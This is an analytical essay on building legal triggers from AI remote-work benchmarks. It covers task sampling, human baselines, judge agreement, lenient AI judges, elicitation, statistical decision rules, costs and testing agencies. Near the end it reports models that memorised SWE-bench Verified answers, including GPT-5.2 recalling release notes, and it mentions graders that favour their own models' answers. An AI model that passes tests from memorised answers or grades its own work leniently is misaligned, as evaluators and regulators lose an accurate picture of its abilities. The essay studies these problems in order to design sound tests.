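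Contracts in the most exposed field, translation, fell by about 7% relative to a field with no exposure. The gap over the last four quarters of the study was 9.6%, so the effect was still growing more than three years after the release. Clients in exposed fields also shifted towards cheaper freelancers and gave less weight to education, experience and past ratings.

These figures probably understate the change in what clients ask for. Siddiq and Zhang could see who got hired but not what clients posted, and they had no data on freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026. They also included only people who had found work in 2022, so newcomers are missing.

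Counts of job posts show larger falls. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. It also cites a count by the data firm Vollna that found writing posts fell by 32% in 2025 and translation posts by 20%. AI is not the only cause. PYMNTS reports that changes to Google search are sending fewer new clients to Upwork, which would reduce posts of every kind.

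Huxiu reported that Upwork's managers told investors AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project on the Remote Labor Index cost $200, and every UpBench job cost less than $500, so both benchmarks draw heavily on the part of the market that is shrinking.

Other jobs are growing. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (June 2025) described a dip in demand for repetitive coding on Upwork, while clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a report with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) cites the report's finding that fixed-price AI-related posts had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same subcategory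 and month. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.

These comparisons suggest that new AI-related projects are larger than ordinary ones, rather than better paid by the hour. They don't show that AI made any particular job bigger, because they compare different jobs. If a task bank weighted by dollars held 100 ordinary jobs at $200 each and 100 AI-related jobs at $304 each, the AI-related jobs would account for 60% of the score.

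The salaried market seems to be changing too. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combined 34.8 million US job postings from public companies with data on how much people use AI agents. Companies whose exposure to agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The slowdown was mainly in non-senior jobs. The study measured exposure indirectly, from how each company's share price moved with the use of agents, but the pattern resembles the one on Upwork. A regulator who sampled salaried tasks instead of freelance ones would therefore face the same problem.

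### Fresh samples and fixed samples

If clients stop posting the jobs that AI can do, a fresh sample will contain a larger share of jobs it can't do. The score may then stall even as the technology improves. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

In the first year, clients post 1,000 jobs, 400 of them easy, and system A completes 28% of the total. By the second year, many clients do the easy jobs themselves with AI, so they post only 100 easy jobs. System B is better than A at every kind of job.

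| Kind of job | Posts, year 1 | Posts, year 2 | System A completes | System B completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 100 | 60% | 90% |
| Medium | 400 | 400 | 10% | 25% |
| Hard | 200 | 200 | 0% | 5% |

System B completes 90 easy, 100 medium and 10 hard jobs from the second year's set, or 200 out of 700 (28.6%). A regulator who drew a fresh sample each year would report almost no progress. On the first year's jobs, B would complete 470 out of 1,000, or 47%. If X were 40, B would trigger the law on the old task bank but not on the new one.

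The real change has so far been much slower than in this example. If easy posts had fallen by a tenth, close to the latest UCLA figure for translation, system B would score 45% on the fresh sample, less than two points below its score on the old one. If they had fallen by 32%, as writing posts did in Vollna's count, it would score about 41%. That is a loss of only six points in a year, but the losses would accumulate if the regulator kept replacing the sample.

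A fixed sample avoids this drift, but its prices become outdated and its briefs refer to software that people no longer use. One of the Index's categories, for example, is partly named after NFTs, digital collectibles that boomed briefly in 2021. A fixed sample would also miss newer AI-related projects, and the risk of contamination grows the longer a task bank stays in use.

A regulator can compare scores on the old and new banks by running the same systems on both. In the example, system A scores 28% on the old bank but only 14.3% on the new one, so the new bank is much harder. System B scores 47% on the old bank and 28.6% on the new one. A score of 40% on the old bank is about 63% of the way from A's score to B's, and the same point on the new bank is about 23%. Lowering X from 40 to 23 when the bank changes would therefore keep the legal standard roughly where it was. Some exam boards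 adjust the pass mark in a similar way when one year's paper is harder than the last.

This requires the regulator to keep old systems running, but companies often retire their models. An open-weight model would be a useful fixed reference because anyone can download and keep it. Two systems are too few for a reliable conversion, so the regulator should use perhaps ten, with a range of scores. Buying new projects is a minor expense by comparison. At the Index's average price of $41, another 550 samples of past work would cost about $22,500, before cleaning and checking.

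A law about lost work and a law about dangerous general ability should both use a fixed task bank, with conversions when the bank changes. The first has to include the jobs that clients no longer post, because those are the losses. The second needs a standard that doesn't get harder whenever AI takes over another kind of job. A fresh sample shows what clients still pay people to do, which a government might want to know when it plans retraining.

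### Whose work sets the standard

The tester also has to decide which human to compare the AI system with. At least four choices are plausible:

- the freelancer who did the job
- the median bidder, meaning the middle one if someone ranked all the freelancers who offered to do it by the quality of their work
- an expert with as much time as the job needs
- the best work that anyone would do for the same price.

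Suppose a client pays $300 to have a 40-page manual translated, and an AI system's translation has five equally serious errors. With invented figures for the human translations, the AI translation passes two of the standards and fails the other two.

| Human standard | Errors in the human version | AI version with five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer who did the job | 8 | Passes |
| Median bidder | 6 | Passes |
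| Best work at the same price | 3 | Fails |
| Expert | 1 | Fails |

If the client had happened to choose the best bidder, the freelancer's version would have had three errors, and the AI's version would have failed the first standard as well. Much of this luck evens out over hundreds of projects, but a consistent bias in how the tester selects freelancers and projects would remain.

The Remote Labor Index uses the first standard and adds the requirement that a reasonable client would accept the work. It also gives the AI some leeway, because judges must not penalize it for minor flaws that the freelancer's version shares. But the freelancers are probably better than average. They had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and they could choose which past work to offer. Mazeika and colleagues also kept only projects where a reasonable client would accept the human work. Freelancers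 sometimes miss a deadline, misread a brief or walk away, but the set includes none of those failures, so humans score 100% by construction. If real freelancers succeeded on 85% of jobs, an AI system that scored 85% would match them as a group, yet it would appear to fall 15 points short of humans on the Index.

The first standard is cheap because the human work already exists. The median bidder is arguably a fairer choice, but the losing bidders never did the job, so the tester would have to pay for new versions. At the Index's average price of about $633 per project, three more versions of 50 projects would cost around $95,000. The new versions would also show how often a second freelancer matches the first. If that rate were 70%, a legislature could set X at 35%, half the human level. With only 50 projects and one new version of each, the 70% estimate could be off by about 13 points either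 way.

An expert standard makes sense where mistakes are dangerous, as in structural engineering, but it would delay the trigger until well after ordinary freelancers lose work. In a law about jobs, a standard based on the best work at the same price has a similar fault. A client may prefer work with five errors for $5 to work with three errors for $300, so AI can displace the freelancer without ever meeting the standard. For such a law, a standard that combines the median bidder with a cost limit comes closest to how clients choose.

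All four standards assume that people did the human work themselves. Huxiu reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr, another platform, use AI tools. If a translator runs the manual through the same AI system and spends an hour correcting three of its five errors, the translator's version has two errors and the AI's version, with five, fails the comparison, although the AI did most of the work. As more freelancers work this way, the human standard rises as the models improve. An AI system could then keep failing the comparison even as people contribute less to the "human" work each year.

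AI help may also bring the four standards closer together. Siddiq and Zhang found that in fields exposed to AI, freelancers with strong records lost part of their advantage. One explanation they consider is that AI narrows the gap in quality between strong and weak freelancers' work, though they measured hiring, not quality. If that explanation is right, the median bidder and the expert may soon produce much the same translation.

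A statute can address freelancers' use of AI by specifying how the human work is done as well as who does it. The simplest rule would use projects that freelancers finished before ChatGPT came out, but these would soon be out of date, and models may have trained on some of them. The alternative is to commission new work from freelancers who agree not to use AI, and to pay them for the extra hours this takes.

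## Scoring the work and deciding when the line is crossed

Once a law has settled whose work sets the human standard, someone has to judge whether an AI system's files meet it. On the Remote Labor Index, people do this by imagining themselves as the client.

### From files to a verdict

Mazeika and colleagues trained their judges with videos and written instructions. Each judge reads the brief, examines the professional's files and then the AI's, gives a mark from 1 to 3, and writes a justification. A mark of 2 or 3 is a pass. Three judges work independently and the majority decides, though the third is unnecessary if the first two agree.

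The judges had a soft limit of 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, while the professional had taken a median of 11.5 hours to do the work. Judging was quick because most of the failures in 2025 were obvious and the judges had instructions to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Better work will take longer to judge. At the 2025 pace, three judges would need a combined 137 hours or so for all 240 projects, which would cost roughly $6,800 at $50 an hour.

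In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about what helps judges think like a paying customer instead of reacting to surface polish. They also note that the number of judges in later rounds is unstated. A statute would have to specify both the number of judges and their training, because a developer who disputes a result will challenge those first.

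### Why the judges have no checklist

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project and found them inadequate, especially for design. A logo can have the right name, colours and file format and still look like an amateur's work. The researchers therefore had judges assess each deliverable as a whole.

Checklists work better when an expert can write down the right answer in advance. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, has 200 professional tasks that involve reading visual material such as blueprints, circuit diagrams and X-rays. Each task has about 71 criteria on average, and each criterion states the value or property the grader should find. On a sample of 50 tasks, three human experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of the criteria, and an AI grader agreed with them on 96.2%.

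MKA awards partial credit, but the model clause needs a yes or no for each project. Singh and colleagues do not report how often a system meets every criterion of a task, because one small mistake by the system or the grader would fail the whole task. They report that the AI grader wrongly fails 2.1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets. If those errors are independent, a flawless deliverable with 71 criteria has only a 22% chance of passing them all.

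A law could set the pass mark at 90% of the criteria instead, but then a report might pass with its most important figure wrong. Drafters could make the essential criteria compulsory if experts could pick them out. MKA's experts labelled 94.5% of their criteria as primary objectives, which suggests that picking out the essential ones is difficult. For a task bank that includes design, music and video, an overall judgment by several people is probably the better method, although it is harder to review in court.

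### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That sounds excellent, but when almost everything fails, judges agree often even if they decide at random. If two judges each pass a share p of the work and ignore what is in the files, then:

chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 5%, chance agreement is already 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this effect. It is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

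kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This gives about 0.41 for the Index. The 5% is an assumption. Final scores in that round ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, but individual judges probably passed a somewhat higher share, since a majority vote discards any pass that only one judge gave.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, an article in a medical journal, criticizes kappa using two examples. In both, a pair of rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 patients, but kappa is 0.63 when they see the disease progressing in 37% of patients and lower when they see it in 80%. A low kappa on the Index may therefore partly reflect how rare passes were.

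Agreement on passes alone is more informative, because passes determine the score. If each judge passes 5% of the work and two judges disagree on 5.6% of it, both pass only 2.2%. So when one judge passed a project, a second would have passed it about 44% of the time, whereas when one judge failed a project, a second would have failed it 97% of the time.

By comparison, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that its human graders agreed only 70.8% of the time. But the best models on that test were close to parity with professionals, and graders who tossed a coin would agree about half the time. By this rough estimate, the GDPval graders' agreement was about 42% of the way from chance to perfect, almost the same as for the Index's judges.

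Patwardhan and colleagues also found that agreement was highest for the weakest models. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets better, and suggest addressing this with more experienced judges and more time.

### Disagreement close to the threshold

When the best agent had completed only six projects, it was so far below any likely legal threshold that a few disputed verdicts didn't matter. Fable 5.2 has now completed 99. If X were 40%, the threshold would be 96 projects, so whether the law applied would depend on three verdicts.

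If the 94.4% describes pairs of judges, a panel of three would split two to one on about 20 of the 240 projects. If agreement dropped to 85%, it would split on 54. Careless errors in both directions mostly cancel over 240 projects, but a panel slightly more lenient than last year's shifts the overall score. A regulator could check for this by mixing in some deliverables from earlier rounds without telling the judges, then comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

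Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, which was easy because there were few. Two of them also reviewed deliverables from 50 random projects for work that judges had wrongly failed, and found none. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. On 240 projects, that rate would mean about 14 wrongly failed deliverables, more than twice the best agent's number of passes, so its true score could have been around 8% instead of 2.5%.

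Rechecking only the passes can lower a score but never raise it. That is a sensible precaution for researchers who don't want to exaggerate what AI can do, but in a legal test it would favour the developer. A regulator should recheck the same proportion of passes and failures.

### Replacing the judges with an AI

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate human judging, which is slow to organize, by building an AI judge. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted one cut-off so that the judge's pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human judges' rate, then tried the judge on two newer models.

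| Model whose work was judged | Human judges pass | AI judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

If X had been 15, the AI judge would have brought both newer models under the law, and the human judges neither.

The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. The judge has to open a 3D model in the right program and look around it, which current agents do poorly. GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture, made with an image generator, would fool any judge that didn't inspect the geometry. Newer models probably also make work that looks better at a glance, so a cut-off tuned on cruder work is too generous.

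Dividing the AI judge's score by a fixed correction factor wouldn't be reliable. The factor was about 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8, but it has to fall as models improve, because scores can't exceed 100% and a score of 41.3% from human judges multiplied by 2.3 is already 95%. To find the right factor for each new model, the regulator would need human judges to score that model's work, which is the expense it was trying to avoid.

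Other automated graders also tend to be lenient. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated scores were on average 6.4 percentage points higher than human ones. MKA's grader passes 7.1% of the criteria that experts fail, but fails only 2.1% of those they pass. GDPval's grader, built on GPT-5, agrees with human experts 65.7% of the time, and less often when it grades OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

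This evidence rules out an AI judge as the sole basis for a fixed legal threshold, at least for projects like the Index's, but one could still be useful in other ways. The Center's judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 out of a possible 1. A rule that covered the three best systems, whatever they scored, would depend only on that order. A regulator could also run the AI judge every month and call in human judges when the score it gave a system approached X. As long as the AI judge remains lenient, it will raise false alarms more often than it misses a system.

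### How hard the tester tries

The way a tester elicits work from an AI system can change the result. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Index's projects by typing commands and 0.8% by using a desktop's screen and mouse, though the gap is only two projects and may be luck. The changes between the original tests and those of July 2026 were much larger.

| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default | Up to 24 hours |
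| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little relevant software installed in advance | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review before submission | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

The spending cap hardly mattered in 2025, because the average deliverable cost $2.34 and no run reached $30. The critic gives a system a way to use more of its budget. It checks the work as a demanding client might, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The working agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center says this helps because working agents tend to overrate their own output.

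Brand and Burnham think the first round probably understated what the models could do. Photoshop, for instance, doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used, so they had to use weaker substitutes. The command-line scaffold pushed models towards a particular video generator, whose faults, such as garbled lettering, lowered their scores. But a better set-up doesn't guarantee a high score. Opus 4.5 had more software and much more time than the earlier models, and still completed only nine projects.

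Even a paragraph of instructions can change a model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and look at them as images before submitting them. The share of runs in which it inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 had scored 38.8% on GDPval, so with X at 40, the better prompt could have brought the same model under the law.

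MKA gives every model the same scaffold, which makes the comparison fair. The Center now gives each model the scaffold that suits it best, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, and adds a tool for operating graphical programs. A law that depends on what AI systems can do should use the Center's approach, because a system that can do the job may still fail if the tester gives it the wrong tools.

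### The model or the model with its scaffold

The law also has to specify whether a score applies to a model or to a product built on it, such as Manus, the agent with the top score in the first round.

Scoring the product is precise but takes more work, since five models in four scaffolds make 20 combinations to test. It could also require a start-up to protect a model that it only rents. Scoring the model is simpler. The tester runs it in several good scaffolds, including any that its developer sells or uses internally, and counts the best result. If that result is past X, the developer must meet the duties, even if somebody else wrote the scaffold.

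Developers will object, fairly, that they can't control what others build. Legislators could address this by starting the duties, say, 90 days after a published retest. A law about dangerous abilities should probably score the model this way, because the same model can go into many products. For a law about lost work, scoring the product makes more sense, because clients choose between a freelancer and something they can buy.

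### How many projects are enough

Fable 5's score of 15.8% comes from 38 passes in 240 projects. A different set of 240 projects would have given a somewhat different score. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of passes and n is the number of projects. The formula gives Fable 5 a margin of 4.6 points, or an interval of roughly 11% to 20%. Scale Labs publishes the score without an interval.

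This calculation treats the projects as a random sample of a larger body of work. A statute could avoid sampling error by defining X as a share of one fixed list of 240 projects, but the threshold would then measure performance only on that list, not on remote work in general. The formula also omits errors that affect every project, such as a lenient panel or a poor scaffold, so the real uncertainty is greater.

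The margin of error is largest near 50%, where it is about 6.3 points either way with 240 projects. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,400 projects, ten times as many as the Index has. If the same share of work samples proved unusable as on the Index, the regulator would have to buy about 5,500 samples for about $225,000. Running one system at $150 a project would add $360,000, and judging its work at the 2025 pace would add $68,000. The total, before cleaning and checking, is roughly $650,000, which is under 1% of Heim and Koessler's estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations. The regulator could also reuse the projects to test other systems.

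Partial credit gives a precise score from fewer tasks. Fable 5.2 earned 73.3% of the weighted marks on MKA's 200 tasks, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If it had passed 73.3% of 200 tasks outright, the margin would have been 6.1 points. But a regulator who used partial credit would be measuring the average quality of the work rather than how often a client would accept it.

### Decision rules

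A statute also has to specify what the tester does with an uncertain score. Suppose X is 15% and the test has 240 projects. The table shows how often each of five rules would wrongly cover a system that completes 12% of such projects in the long run, and how often each would miss one that completes 18%.

| The law applies if | Passes needed | Wrongly covers the 12% system | Misses the 18% system |
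|---|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches X | 27 of 240 | 67% | Under 1% |
| The score itself reaches X | 36 of 240 | 9% | 10% |
| The lower end of the interval reaches X | 49 of 240 | Under 1% | 81% |
| Two tests on fresh projects both reach X | 36 of 240, twice | 1% | 18% |
| Two tests on fresh projects reach X when combined | 72 of 480 | 3% | 4% |

Fable 5, with 38 passes, would come under the law if the score or the upper end of the interval had to reach X. If the lower end had to reach X, Fable 5 would need 11 more passes.

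Using the score itself treats the two errors about equally, which is reasonable if the duties are light, like publishing a report. A government should require stronger proof before it bans the use of a system, and it can do so by using the lower end of the interval. But that rule misses four out of five systems at 18%, and imperfect elicitation already tends to make systems look weaker than they are. A legislature worried about catastrophic misuse would therefore do better to use the upper end and keep the first duties light.

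Repeated tests can make the trigger more or less accurate, depending on how the statute combines the results. If a single result above X is enough, a developer that tests every month will eventually cross by luck. A system with a true rate of 12% has about a 45% chance of crossing at least once in six tests on fresh projects. Requiring two results above X makes this less likely but misses more of the stronger systems. Combining the two tests into one larger sample costs the same and produces fewer total errors than requiring both results to be above X.

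The new tests must use new projects. If the first 240 projects happen to suit a system, they will suit it again when it repeats them. A practical rule might be to start with 240 projects and add another 240 only if the interval includes X, with the stopping points fixed in advance so that nobody can keep testing until they get the answer they want.

### Converting a score into FLOP

To calibrate a work score against California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator needs the score and training compute of a range of models. The scores are public, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their models on the Index. The regulator can often estimate the compute of open-weight models from their parameter and training token counts, but most of the published scores are for proprietary systems.

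The existing outside estimates of training compute are of limited help. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which completed five projects, or 2.1%. X would have to be 2.1% or lower to cover it. That would also cover Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which completed only three projects. Without compute figures for those models, we can't tell whether X sorts them correctly.

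The early scores are also too imprecise for this. Five passes in 240 are compatible with a long-run pass rate from 0.7% to 4.8%, and the published score of every system tested before July 2026 lies within that range. The scores did not rise steadily with each generation either. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored below much older systems.

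Scores now differ enough between models for a calibration to be possible in principle, though not from public data. A regulator could ask developers for their compute figures in confidence, run perhaps 30 models in the same set-up, including many below the threshold, and fit a curve.

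## Tests built by government and evidence collected afterwards

A regulator needs a large supply of freelance projects to calibrate or apply a remote-work trigger. An agency can build a task bank before the models it will test exist, and keep the projects secret until it needs them. Or it can collect evidence afterwards, either by scoring models on archived jobs that people completed for clients, or by observing what AI systems do and earn on contracting platforms once they are on the market. The Remote Labor Index combines both approaches, since it is a mostly secret task bank made largely from old jobs.

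### Buying and cleaning the work

An agency would probably start as Mazeika and colleagues did, by hiring freelancers in each category and buying samples of their past work. The researchers accepted a project only if the freelancer explicitly confirmed having the right to sell it. That confirmation may be enough for research, but an agency that has to defend its test in court needs more, because freelance contracts often transfer the rights to the client on payment.

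The agency could ask the client for permission as well, which would be slow and would lose some projects. Or it could commission new work and own it outright. At the Index's average price of $633, 2,400 new projects would cost about $1.5 million. Nobody would have posted the work online, and the contract could forbid the freelancer to use AI. But the government would be the only client, so the test would no longer reflect what people buy.

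Old work also needs a lot of editing. Mazeika and colleagues blurred clients' faces, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and asked freelancers for sharper copies of poor images. They converted files that judges couldn't open and rewrote every brief under the same three headings. For some projects, they had to tell judges to ignore features of the human version that the brief didn't ask for. Any of these changes can make a project easier or harder, so an agency should keep the original files in case a developer challenges a change.

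### What a bank of 2,400 projects would cost

The Index helps estimate the cost of building a bank of 2,400 projects, ten times its own size. Its team bought 550 samples from 358 freelancers and ended up with 240 projects, but only about 207 of those came through job posts on the platform. An agency that bought every sample through job posts should therefore expect to keep about 38% of them. It would need roughly 6,400 samples, more than the 5,500 implied by the Index's overall ratio of samples to projects.

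In this estimate, the sample price and the $150 running cost come from the Index and its later tests. The staff hours and hourly rates are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 6,400 at $41 | $262,000 |
| Hiring and contracts | 4,200 freelancers, one staff hour each at $75 | $315,000 |
| Rejecting unsuitable samples | 4,000, one hour each at $75 | $300,000 |
| Cleaning and checking the rest | 2,400, six hours each at $75 | $1,080,000 |
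| **Building the bank** | | **about $2 million** |
| Running one system on every project | $150 per project | $360,000 |
| Judging its work | Three judges, half an hour each at $50 an hour | $180,000 |
| **Testing one system on the whole bank** | | **$540,000** |

Cleaning is the largest and least certain cost. If each project took 12 hours to clean instead of six, the bank would cost about $3 million.

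A bank this size is probably most useful as a supply of ten separate tests of 240 projects each. Running and judging one test would cost $54,000. If the agency never reused projects, each test would also use up about $196,000 worth of them, at roughly $815 per project.

### Keeping the tasks secret

Reusing projects is risky because a test exposes them to the company being tested. Mazeika and colleagues published ten projects as examples and kept the other 230 private. But many leading models run only on servers that their developer controls, so a tester has to send even private briefs and files there. A contract can require the developer to delete them, but an outsider would find it hard to check that the developer had done so.

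NIST, the US standards agency, launched a voluntary programme called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* in summer 2026. Developers submit a model, and NIST scores it in a closed environment on data the developers never see. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, and publishes the results. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, which are very different from freelance work, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on new tasks.

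The same arrangement would be harder to use for a remote-work trigger. Developers may not want to hand over their most valuable models, and an agent that makes videos or floor plans needs a lot of outside software. A reasonable compromise would be to test on the developer's servers with a deletion agreement, then retire the projects after one or two uses.

### Refreshing the bank and hearing appeals

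Replacing a quarter of the bank each year would cost about $490,000, but AI could supply some new tasks much more cheaply. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had an AI model write practical exams for tasks such as preparing a budget or a tax return. The model made up the data, wrote an answer key and a scoring program, and discarded an exam if the key couldn't get full marks after repeated attempts. Because such exams can be new every time, a model is less likely to have trained on them.

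However, the method covers little of the work. Of 2,058 core tasks in business, finance, management, computing and mathematics, only 149 (7%) were suitable for a text-only exam without tools. The exams also involve no client, and the model that writes each exam also checks whether it makes sense. They would work better as a cheap screen to decide which systems get the full test than as replacements for the projects.

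A developer that faces new duties because of a score will also want to see the evidence. To give it a fair hearing, the agency could show the developer's experts the disputed projects in a secure room, then retire those projects. Retiring 20 projects would cost only about $16,000.

Developers who want to avoid being covered by the law will appeal only the passes, which would bias the score downwards, just as rechecking only the passes would. For every disputed pass, the appeal panel should therefore also review a randomly chosen failure.

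### Which agencies could run it

In the US, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, until recently called CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has some relevant experience. In May, its parent agency, NIST (2026), announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments, and said developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. In March, NIST (2026) had named "workforce or productivity uplift" as something its evaluation research could help people measure.

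But the centre is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its funding as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million to do the work the government's AI Action Plan has already assigned it. Building the bank and testing ten systems on 240 projects each would cost about $2.5 million in the first year, a quarter of the $10 million figure.

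Congress may provide more. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But money alone won't staff the centre. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported.

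The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to ABC News, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. If a legal trigger were run this way, companies and the public couldn't check whether the agency treated everyone alike, which is also a weakness of the classified cyber benchmark.

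The UK's AI Security Institute looks better prepared. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers, though still not much. They also say that evaluators in general may avoid damaging findings for fear of losing access to the next model, because developers mostly take part voluntarily. An institute that had to decide whether a company owed legal duties would need a statutory right to test.

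The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has the legal powers that the other two lack. It could also use outside testers, since the EU's voluntary code of practice already commits signatories to independent external evaluations when they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, so qualified evaluators may be hard to find.

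An agency could also hire a contractor. Scale AI described an earlier agreement with the US centre under which government would help create benchmarks and an outside firm would run the tests. It argued that building in-house capacity would be costly and slow. In October 2026 the company published a test of chemistry risks, its first benchmark through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale knows how to do this work because it jointly built the Remote Labor Index, but it also sells data to AI developers, so the government should keep control of the tasks and the final score.

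### Who writes the measure

Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal of the same name that would give the US centre a mandatory role in testing frontier models. Khan's main criticism is that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Under the proposal, the centre would work out methods later with the companies whose models it tests.

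A remote-work trigger is somewhat less exposed to this criticism, because working tests exist and their human standard comes mostly from jobs that clients paid for. But nobody has agreed on one measure for remote work either, and the same model's scores on existing tests can differ by nearly 70 percentage points. The agency would also need developers' help to choose scaffolds and settings. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, and would have the agency publish its methods, get outsiders to validate them, and keep the final say. This is good advice for a work test, because a seemingly technical choice such as the spending cap can decide who is covered.

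Khan also doubts that the US needs a new industry of licensed private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could test their systems itself, perhaps sooner and more independently than private assessors could. This argument is weaker for a work test, because start-ups could build capable products from other companies' models, leaving many more systems to check.

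Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. In a work test, judging would probably take the most time. Ten full-time judges could assess one system's work on 240 projects in about a week, but would need nearly ten weeks for all 2,400. The agency could therefore meet a short deadline if it started with the smaller sample.

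### Scoring models on archived jobs

Archived jobs need less preparation than a new task bank because the platform already holds the records. An agency with access to those records could also draw its own random sample instead of relying on the work that freelancers choose to offer.

The main difficulty is choosing how old the jobs should be.

| When the freelancer finished the job | Could the model have trained on it? | Could the freelancer have used AI? |
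|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Yes | Unlikely |
| Between that release and the end of the model's training data | Yes | Yes |
| After the end of the model's training data | No, but it might find the work online during the test | Quite likely |

Paying new freelancers to redo recent jobs from the archive without AI would largely avoid both problems. But 240 projects at the Index's average price would cost about $152,000, which would use up most of the savings.

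Contamination would probably vary by type of work. A bookkeeper's spreadsheet rarely leaves the client's computer, while a logo, a web page or a translated manual often ends up on the public internet, where a developer may collect it as training data without knowing it belongs to a test. A high score on old logo jobs would therefore deserve more suspicion than a high score on old spreadsheet jobs.

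### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The best-documented case of a test that was built from archived work and later stopped being useful is in software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, used real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects and the code that people had written in response. A model was given the report and the old code, wrote a change, and succeeded if its code passed hidden tests. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which the industry then used widely.

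Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged others to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular name for a new function.

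That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. If a model could solve them only by having seen the answers, a model that had not seen them could score at most about 84%. A law that set X at 85% would then have covered only models that had seen some of the answers or guessed very well.

OpenAI also found that models had already seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes describing the change it was supposed to work out for itself. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini recalled details of a fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

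As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in which tests the industry uses, but *SWE-bench Verified*, by the independent evaluator Epoch AI, also labels the test "Flawed".

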